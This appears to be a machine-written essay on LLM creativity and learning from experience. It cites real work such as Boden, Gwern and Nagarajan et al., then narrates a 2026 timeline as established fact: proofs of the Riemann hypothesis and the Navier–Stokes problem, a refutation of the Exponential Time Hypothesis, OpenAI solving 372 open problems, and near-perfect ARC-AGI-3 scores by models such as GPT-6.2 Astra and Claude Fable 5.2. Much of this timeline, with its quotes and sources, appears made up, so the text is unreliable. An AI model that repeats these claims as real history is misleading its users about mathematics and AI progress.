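Defenders of LLMs often reply that human creativity is recombination too. Shakespeare borrowed many of his plots, and Kekulé used a familiar shape, the ring, to explain the structure of benzene. Even a process with no understanding can produce new things by varying and selecting old ones, which is how evolution produced the diversity of life.

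A calculation supports the reply. A model that chooses from 50,000 word fragments can write about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 fragments. These texts include a statement of every theory that anyone could explain in that space, so some rearrangement of words expresses each such theory. The critics' second premise is therefore false if the parts are words. It may be true if the parts are whole theories, but then the first premise is doubtful, because nobody has shown that LLMs can rearrange only whole theories.

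However, the reply proves little, because almost all of the texts in that calculation are gibberish and a machine that chose at random would never find a good one. Boden says that the ideas in a creative combination need some intelligible link that makes the result worth having, unlike marbles shaken in a bag. Even if all creativity is recombination, defenders of the robustness view still have to show that LLMs can find valuable combinations and recognise them.

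### Daydreaming

*LLM Daydreaming*, an essay by Gwern, accepts that insight comes from combining ideas and asks why LLMs have so few insights. It suggests two reasons. Their weights are frozen, so, like people with amnesia, they cannot build on what they have just worked out. They also think only when someone gives them a task, whereas a person's mind keeps making connections in the background.

The essay proposes a loop that would run continuously:

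1. The system draws two items at random from its memory.
2. One model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Another model judges whether the result is new, coherent and useful.
4. The system stores the good results, which become material for further combinations.

A memory of 10,000 items contains about 50 million pairs, and each new idea adds another 10,000. The process would therefore be hard to exhaust, but it would require a lot of computation because nearly all pairs yield nothing useful. Gwern guesses that the background search might take up to 20 times as much computation as the work that users request.

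The judging step is the weak point. Suppose one pair in 10,000 leads to a good idea, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. The system would then store about 100 bad ideas for every good one and use them in later combinations. Gwern wonders whether results should pass some outside check before the system stores them.

Gwern wanted to explain why no LLM had yet made a major breakthrough. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures in mathematics, so if a faculty is missing, its absence doesn't prevent every kind of major result. But people had already posed those conjectures, and the essay is mainly about connections that nobody knows to ask for. The proposal's great advantage is that developers could test it by building the loop it describes and seeing whether good ideas become more common.

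### Planning the punchline

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether next-word training itself hinders originality. It is hard to judge whether an idea is new to a model trained on much of the internet, so they invented small tasks in which a program can check every output.

One task imitates riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but whoever makes up the riddle has to think of it first. Each "parent" item in the task had many "children", just as "sneakers" is linked to both "shoes" and "spies". The model saw examples of two children followed by their parent and had to produce new examples. In a second task, it had to find three items all linked to one another.

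Both tasks are simple versions of combinational creativity. Two others, which represent exploratory creativity, required the model to write a scrambled list of links that would form a single ring or a single line when put in order. The model got no credit for changing only the names of the items. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test transformational creativity.

They scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from its other outputs.

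Next-word training makes the riddle task harder than necessary. During training, the model is given both children before it predicts the parent, so it only needs to find the parent they share. This is easy to learn but gives the model no practice in choosing a parent first, so it has to learn which children belong together one pair at a time. With 10 parents of 100 children each, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings. A model with too few examples tends to memorise the ones it has.

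Two alternatives worked better. In "teacherless" training, the model predicts the whole sequence without seeing the correct earlier items, so it can't use the shortcut. Adding this to the training of Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion weights, raised its scores on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the first two. Diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, scored up to five times higher than a next-word model of similar size. In most cases, the next-word models did worse because they repeated their training examples.

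The researchers also put a string of random characters in front of every training example, and a new random string in front of every request. Models trained this way gave varied answers even when they always chose the most probable next word. This may be because the random string lets the model settle on a single idea at the start, but Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't fully understand the effect.

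These results identify a weakness in one way of training, but they come from small models and artificial tasks. Small networks gained little or nothing from teacherless training. On news summarisation, it made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied. The researchers also expect the disadvantage of next-word training to shrink with more data, which would fit the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger commercial model, sometimes chose a rhyme before it began the line.

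A reasoning model might also avoid the problem by writing the punchline in its reasoning before it writes the riddle. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that this would be efficient when there are too many possible ideas to write out, but they did not test it. For now, their experiments support the weak form of the missing-ingredient view more than the strong one, because the same network became more original with different training.

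### Which objections can experiments test?

The objections differ in whether any result could count against them:

| Claim about LLMs | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| They only rearrange existing ideas | Nothing, until someone specifies the parts and the allowed rearrangements |
| They only interpolate | Failure outside the convex hull, which does not happen |
| Their creativity isn't authentic | Nothing about what they can produce |
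| They copy without understanding | Failure when the rules change or there is nothing similar to copy |
| They fill in templates | Failure when the most similar familiar problem is misleading |
| Their concepts are fixed | Failure to use a concept that was absent from their training |
| They lack background thought and lasting memory | More good ideas once developers add both |
| Next-word training discourages planning | More original work after other kinds of training |

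The claim about authenticity comes from the creativity theorist Mark Runco, whose work Budd and Scarfe discuss. He accepts that AI has produced new and effective work but calls it "pseudo-creativity" because machines have no motives or experience of their own to express. That may matter a great deal in art. But a machine that made every future discovery in physics would still lack motives and experience in this sense, so their absence can't explain why a model fails at a task.

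Developers could test the claim about concepts by removing every trace of angular momentum from a model's training data, explaining the idea to the model and then giving it unfamiliar problems. Success would show that a model can learn a new concept from an explanation. In a harder version, they would give the model only the relevant observations, to see whether it can form the concept itself.

Transformational creativity is harder to test because judges may not recognise it. Boden gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by withholding a concept whose value is already known, but judges may take years to evaluate an idea that is new to everyone.

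## How original are AI's results in mathematics and science?

If LLMs can form new ideas, a model that has read most of what people have written should make discoveries. Until 2025 LLMs had made almost none, and Dwarkesh Patel kept asking AI researchers why. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode with Bricken and Douglas, he argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would keep noticing connections between fields. His example was Don Swanson, who noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain in much the same way as a migraine does, and magnesium supplements turned out to help people with migraines. Patel did not know of any LLM that had made such a connection.

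The blogger Scott Alexander had replied that people miss most of these connections too. Someone can use two related words for years without noticing their common origin, because nobody has time to compare everything they know with everything else. Douglas blamed the models' training. He thought pretraining gave them flexible knowledge but not research skills, which people learn during a PhD and by trying things out. In his view, models would need a lot of reinforcement learning on similar work before they made discoveries.

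In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, Goedecke considered another excuse, that big ideas often come from experiments and a model can't run any. But mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and as far as he knew, LLMs had not produced an interesting result in mathematics either. Mathematics was therefore one of the critics' best examples, but their case has since weakened most there.

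### From small improvements to famous conjectures

The first results were modest. By late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months. That October, OpenAI executives deleted posts about problems that GPT-5 had supposedly solved, because the model had only found solutions that people had already published.

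In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated that AI tools could solve about one or two per cent of open problems with minimal help, The Decoder reported. He warned that many 50-year-old problems had received very little attention.

Progress then became very fast. In May, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem that an LLM had resolved. In September, its model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems at once. Five more results followed by early December:

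- **The local smoothing conjecture** (1991) says that waves can concentrate strongly only in brief, exceptional moments. Veja's *Entenda anúncio da OpenAI, criadora do ChatGPT* explains that mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved it in all of them. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which says that a shape containing a needle in every direction must be large in a certain sense, even if it has no volume.
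- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis** (1999) said that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it.
- **The Riemann hypothesis** (1859) says where a function called the zeta function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected frequency. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude.
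- **The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture** predicts how often number systems fail, in various ways, to break numbers into primes uniquely. A team of Google DeepMind agents proved one case of it.
- **The minimum spanning tree problem** asks for the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network. A linear-time algorithm, whose work grows only in proportion to the size of the network, had existed since the 1990s, but it relied on random choices. GPT-6.2 Astra came up with the main ideas for one that doesn't.

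The mathematician Nets Katz called Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl's proof of the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions a "once-in-a-century kind of result", according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025). The local smoothing conjecture is harder still. Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (2023) places it at the top of a hierarchy in which each conjecture implies the one below, with Kakeya at the bottom.

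### How Claude refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables that can be true or false. The task is to find out whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the exponential time hypothesis said every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Under the hypothesis, better algorithms could lower c, but never to zero.

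The new algorithms need about 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any constant c > 0, the algorithms take fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, gives the clearest account of how Anthropic's version works:

1. The algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares an edge. Each edge carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of strings on its edges. To count the solutions, one multiplies the table entries for each choice of strings and adds up the products.
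2. The two ends of an edge must use the same string. The algorithm rewrites a whole group of these equality conditions as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs. The sum is exactly equal to the original, but each term is cheap to calculate if one handles the nodes in the right order, which differs from term to term.
3. It merges groups of nodes and applies the same trick to the smaller network that results.

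Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant, about 1/√2 in the best version. Starting from ten nodes, two levels would require 10,000 nodes and halve the exponent, and four levels would require 10¹⁶ nodes and quarter it. Doubling the logarithm of the number of nodes therefore divides the exponent by about √2, which produces the √log n in the running time.

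Nobody will use the algorithm, because the problems on which it would beat the best existing methods are too large. Majdoddin calculated that in a simple case, with as many conditions as variables, it would overtake them only at about 2^33,858 conditions. His improvements reduced this to about 2^420, or 10¹²⁶, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The AI model combined networks of tables, fast matrix multiplication and recursion, all of which were familiar. Majdoddin defined the method as a general model of computation and compared it with the two standard ways of evaluating such networks, both of which it contains as special cases. The method gains nothing over existing ones with three tables or fewer, but with four it beats a limit that applies to both standard methods, provided that two recent results on matrix multiplication hold. A researcher who combined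 known tools in this way would ordinarily get credit for a new technique.

The result also went against expert opinion. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, researchers widely believed the hypothesis and had based hundreds of papers on it. If an LLM could only fill in the most common pattern in its training data, it should have treated the hypothesis as true. (A prompt that asked for a refutation would weaken this argument.)

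People quickly understood the main idea. Within days, the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell published an exposition, which Fortnow recommends, that aimed for simplicity rather than the best possible speed. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People could apparently have found the idea themselves, but nobody had in 27 years.

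### Old ideas or new ones in the Riemann proof?

In August 2026, an unreleased Claude model failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, but it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Anthropic acknowledged that the result drew on decades of earlier research. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the result did not bring a proof of the hypothesis any closer.

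The October release then included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that if a person had done this, it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

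This proof is the best evidence about how AI finds such results, because mathematicians have had time to study it. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that it uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. In Boden's terms, it looks like combinational creativity. Patel had asked why models that know so much don't combine what they know. Here a model did, within a single field and on a question that people had already asked.

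A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. At first glance, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from the October proof. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Two independent groups had confirmed it by the next day. Claude's explanation in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, called the situation ridiculous: "we just don't know what the proof is."

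In March 2026, Tao told Patel that mathematicians prize problems like this one because they are fairly sure that solving one requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, the proof contains at least one of the two; if not, existing tools were enough and people had overestimated the problem. A new type of mathematics would be close to Boden's transformational creativity, and a new connection would be a more ambitious version of what Swanson did. James Maynard, also at Oxford, says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough.

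Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37". The program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and commentators at first took it for a mistake. People later came to understand the move, and it changed how they played. Whether the Riemann proof will have a similar effect depends on whether anyone can extract the ideas from its 17 million lines.

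### How much did people help, and how often did the models fail?

Human involvement varied a great deal. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that Claude found the core of that algorithm with no human input. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published the spanning-tree algorithm under their own names, but wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify. Scott Aaronson discusses their paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents that produced the Cohen–Lenstra result, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, though he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

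The October release is the most useful for measuring independence, because OpenAI used much the same method on a large number of problems. It said that almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. They also give the denominator that announcements of this kind often lack:

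| | Number | Share of the 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% |
| Of these, solved completely | about 234 | 6% |
| Of these, solved only in special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |

The model solved 6% of the problems in a few weeks. These were major open problems, and no mathematician could have solved that many in that time.

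OpenAI has not released data on the problems its model could not solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Those failures would be very informative for the dispute over reliability, because repeated attempts would show how many were random slips and how many were blind spots. Without the data, nobody outside the company can tell which were more common.

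After OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, an academic who had been working on the problem with an Anthropic researcher suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. For the results it released later in October, OpenAI asked outside experts to make sure that researchers received credit for ideas its models had used. Without such a check, it is hard to say how much of a proof is original.

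### An unreliable generator with a strict checker

Mathematics is special because a computer can check a proof completely. If a model finds a valid proof only once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000. A program can check all 5,000 attempts, which no human referee could do if each were a long paper. Pass@k therefore matters much more here than pass^k. This fits the robustness view. If models have the ability and lack only dependability, they should make discoveries first where their mistakes are easy to discard. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a direct example, an agent that proposed proof strategies, checked every step in Lean and solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

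Goedecke had objected that earlier systems of this type were too much like random search. A random number generator connected to a program that recognises primes will produce new primes, but nobody would say the generator was clever enough to invent them.

The comparison works for primes because they are common. About one in 22 ten-digit numbers is prime, so random guessing soon finds one. But valid proofs of anything interesting are extremely rare among the texts that a model could write. A checker can reject wrong proofs but can't produce a right one, so a system that finds one in a feasible number of attempts succeeds mostly because of its generator. Leech and colleagues also found that only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, which a broad search can sometimes find by chance. Most of the others were general proofs, which need an argument that covers every case.

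The models also seem to depend less on the checker than this picture suggests. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a local smoothing proof that the company's model had found on October 18 and that was formalised in Lean the next day, so the formal check apparently came after the discovery. Most of the October 6 results had no complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues put the share that did at 42%, while the Hindustan Times article counts 127, or 34%. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Experts had not yet read most of the others closely, so more errors may emerge. But a generator that was wrong nearly all the time would have done far worse, so the model must have been fairly good at recognising its own valid arguments.

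A formal check shows that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

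Most of science has no such check. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026), thousands of OpenAI's agents analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. They linked the effects of disrupting genes to findings in the scientific literature and proposed biological mechanisms that might explain those effects. This is much closer to what Swanson did than any proof is. But scientists still have to test the proposals in experiments, which take much longer than the analysis.

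### Choosing problems and building theories

People had already posed nearly all the problems that AI has solved. This matters because mathematicians see proving statements as only part of their work. They also build theories, which introduce concepts that show why a statement is true. The Hindustan Times article on the Riemann proof compares introducing such concepts to inventing negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two.

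In September 2026, 28 Fields Medal winners published an open letter warning that laboratories testing their models on open problems could shut down lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. OpenAI partly accepts the point, since it calls its manuscripts "raw research data" that people must still turn into understanding.

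The response to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an example of this other work, because researchers had to see which question the refutation had made important. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to prove that various problems were hard, and a headline in *WIRED* declared decades of research "irrelevant". In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) looked for a replacement and found an assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^c) steps on formulas of length L, for any constant c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are much slower than that. Brunner and colleagues proved that many of the old results survive under this assumption with only slightly weaker bounds.

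Majdoddin's paper shows a similar division of labour within one project. Claude models searched the literature, developed the proofs, wrote the code and drafted the text. Majdoddin set the research questions and chose which of the proposed directions to follow.

None of this proves that models can't choose good questions. Laboratories have mostly given them existing problems, because solving a famous one impresses people and is easy to recognise. In August, Claude started with the Riemann hypothesis and found a better bound on the zeros of the zeta function, so it could at least recognise a related result worth having. A better test would be to let a model pose its own problems and see whether mathematicians choose to work on them.

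### What happens when researchers test AI's ideas

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research proposals, and others reviewed them alongside proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's ideas averaged about 5.6 and the researchers' about 4.8. The reviewers thought the model's ideas were slightly less feasible.

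In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team tested how well the ideas worked in practice. They randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Ratings of the AI ideas fell more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

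Goedecke thinks the model's ideas seemed novel because they were more random, in the style of "do X with Y". The second study fits this explanation, since an odd combination looks original on paper, and researchers find out whether there was a reason to make it only by carrying it out. Both studies used ideas from a 2024 model, so they don't show how well current models would do. In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a report on more than 1,800 scientists, 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, but that figure doesn't measure how good the ideas were.

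Models also repeat themselves. Si and colleagues had theirs generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 were distinct. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, found that different models give similar answers. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind people really make, such as for a story or a slogan. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers compared time to a river and most of the rest to a weaver.

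Such sameness would make the background search that Gwern proposed much less productive, because a thousand further attempts would mostly repeat ideas the system already had. It matters less in the mathematical results, because OpenAI's 4,000 problems supplied the variety and each needed only one valid proof. A model that had to choose what to work on would have to supply that variety itself. However, two models do not always produce the same ideas. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month and with the same running time, but they used different constructions.

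### Which objections still stand?

LLMs can do more than repeat what people have written, since no text in their training data contained a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Recombining known ideas can also lead to something important, as it seems to have done in the quasi-Riemann proof. A critic can still call such work derivative, but by that standard most of what mathematicians do would be derivative too.

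Ruthenis's objection about stored templates is much weaker now for the same reason. He would expect models to fail when familiar problems suggest the wrong approach, and for 27 years the familiar approach to 3-SAT was to assume no such algorithm existed. A defender could say that models have very general templates for proofs, but then the objection no longer predicts that they will fail.

Benson-Tilsen's objection that LLMs' concepts are fixed remains open. The algorithm for 3-SAT is a new technique, but it uses concepts that experts already had. If mathematicians find a new and fruitful concept in the Riemann proof, the objection will be hard to maintain. If they find only a vast assembly of existing tools, the objection will stand, but the missing ability would matter less than proponents of the objection thought, because proving the Riemann hypothesis didn't require it.

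The objection about judgement holds up best. In the two studies of research ideas, a model did well until someone had to test its ideas, and in mathematics people chose the questions. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Testing the mechanisms that the agents proposed for mouse brain cells would be a chance to find out, because nobody knows yet which are real.

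## Is learning from experience the missing ingredient?

Scientists who test the mechanisms that OpenAI's agents proposed for mouse brain cells will learn from the failures, and their next guesses should be better. The agents will improve only if someone gives them the results or trains a new model. This ability to learn from experience is the most commonly proposed ingredient that LLMs lack. In June 2025, Patel called the models' inability to learn continually a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve in the next few years, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from August 2025, compares LLMs to employees who are always in their first hour at a new job. Such an employee could be perfectly reliable and still never master the parts of the job that take months to learn.

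### Why models don't learn on the job

Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, so a user's correction affects only the current conversation. This is partly a safeguard, since malicious users could otherwise teach the model to be racist. Updating the weights after release is also technically difficult because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network suddenly loses old knowledge as it learns something new. Researchers first noticed this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large models.

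A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows how this happens. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and with both weights at 0.5, it correctly answers 1 when both inputs are 1. Suppose its developers then train it to answer 2 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Training raises w₁ to 2 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect when x₂ is 0. The network now gets the new case right, but its answer to the old one has changed from 1 to 2.5.

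Weights of 2 and −1 would give the right answer in both cases, and training would find them if the developers kept using the old example alongside the new one. Developers mix old data with new for this reason, but doing so for a large model can mean repeating much of the original training. The brain seems to avoid the problem by dividing the work between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap very little, while the neocortex changes its connections gradually.

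Developers rely on three main substitutes for lasting learning:

- **The context window** is the text a model can take into account at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro's held about 2 million word fragments, or roughly 25 novels.
- **Notes and databases** hold information outside the model, and software retrieves it when it is relevant. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is reading such a file.
- **Adapters** are small sets of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. They suit small adjustments better than large new skills.

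### Lasting learning and fast learning

People who say that LLMs can't learn from experience may mean that they lack continual learning, the ability to retain what they learn, or sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A person with severe amnesia may learn a card game in ten minutes but forget it by the next day. Waymo's self-driving software retains its improvements but needs an enormous amount of practice to make them.

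Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that self-driving software has practised for more than 200 million miles on real roads, plus billions in simulation. The article's author needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, so the software had more than 100,000 times as much practice on real roads alone.

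The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent 16 years watching things move, and passing a driving test is easier than driving with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's software isn't an LLM either. But LLMs also learn very inefficiently. According to Second Thoughts, the leading ones are trained on tens of trillions of word fragments. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would read about 10 billion words.

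Sutskever's complaint that models generalise dramatically worse than people is mainly about sample efficiency, because a learner that generalises well needs fewer examples. He also agreed with Patel about continual learning.

Inefficient learning does little harm where data is plentiful, but it matters in a job that generates few examples. It may also matter for long projects. Second Thoughts points out that reinforcement learning extracts roughly one bit of information from each attempt: whether it succeeded. A model that practised on month-long projects would learn about one bit a month. The actual rate would be higher, because developers can run many attempts at once and models work faster than people, but a person learns far more than one bit from a month's work.

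### What the critics would add

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that a model has no good mechanism for updating its beliefs and knowledge after a failure. He left OpenAI to work on this problem. He would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get unstuck.

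Getting stuck is less of a barrier than it was, since models have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Zhu and colleagues also found that training made agents better at recovering from mistakes. But in both cases the model recovered within a task, so Tworek's point about updating what the model knows still applies once the task is over.

Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik offered a fuller diagnosis in March 2026, which The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* summarises. They distinguish two kinds of learning. Learning by observation scales well but does not separate correlation from cause, while learning by action reveals consequences but takes a huge number of attempts. Toddlers switch between the two constantly. Dupoux and colleagues propose a third system, meta-control, to decide what deserves attention and whether to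 watch, explore or practise. They would produce it by simulated evolution, running millions of artificial lifetimes and keeping the controllers whose agents learned fastest.

LLMs already have some version of learning by observation, through pretraining, and learning by action, through RLVR. On this account, they lack control over their own learning, because engineers choose the data and decide when each stage starts and stops. The proposal is still a plan that would need enormous simulations.

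The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long compared young children to scientists because they experiment to find out how things work. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) uses the folk tale of stone soup, in which a stranger promises to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply the real ingredients. LLMs can look like stone soup because people did the exploring that produced their training data. The comparison is fair for pretraining, but it leaves open whether a model can explore for itself when it has to.

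LeCun has founded a start-up, AMI Labs, to build a different kind of system based on JEPA, a design that predicts a compressed summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. In a video of a tree on a windy day, for example, it doesn't need to predict how each leaf moves. LeCun wants to combine this with a system that acts and learns from the consequences, so that an agent can try out actions in its own model of the world before taking them. A robot running V-JEPA 2, a version built at Meta, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. According to Transformer, such systems can still only simulate fairly short, specific tasks. Some who haven't given up on LLMs are also building world models, including Google DeepMind.

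### Games without instructions

The best-known test of fast learning is ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. In its two predecessors, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. LLMs eventually did well on both, though perhaps partly through practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the new test, reports that Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual number code for colours, in which 3 is green, without being given it.

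The new test consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out numbers, letters and familiar symbols, so that players need only basic expectations about objects, space, motion and purposeful behaviour. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

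The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 harder ones hidden. Nobody can memorise the hidden games, so players score better on them by learning as they play (ARC Prize, 2026).

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, though not necessarily everyone.

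The score for each level compares the number of actions a model takes, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. The model scores (*h*/*a*)², with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

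A model can therefore learn a good deal and still get a low score. If it completed three of five levels, taking twice as many actions as the baseline on each, it would score 10%. But the models of March 2026 scored much lower than that, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%. A model that completed only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored 6.7%.

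### From 0.5% to 100%

Scores then rose very quickly. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, almost 20 times the score of GPT-5.5, released three months earlier. The table shows how models did on hidden games in 2026. With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other software also keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

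| Month | Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them.

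This is strong evidence that an LLM can learn quickly from a little experience without changing its weights. It also weakens the claim that LLMs can't build a model of an unfamiliar world and plan with it. However, the efficiency was only in actions, because the score doesn't count the computation between moves. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $20 a game.

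The paper that launched the benchmark in March had put the gap down to weak exploration, hypothesis revision and planning, as well as weaker reasoning. Later experiments suggest that some models had more of these abilities than their scores showed:

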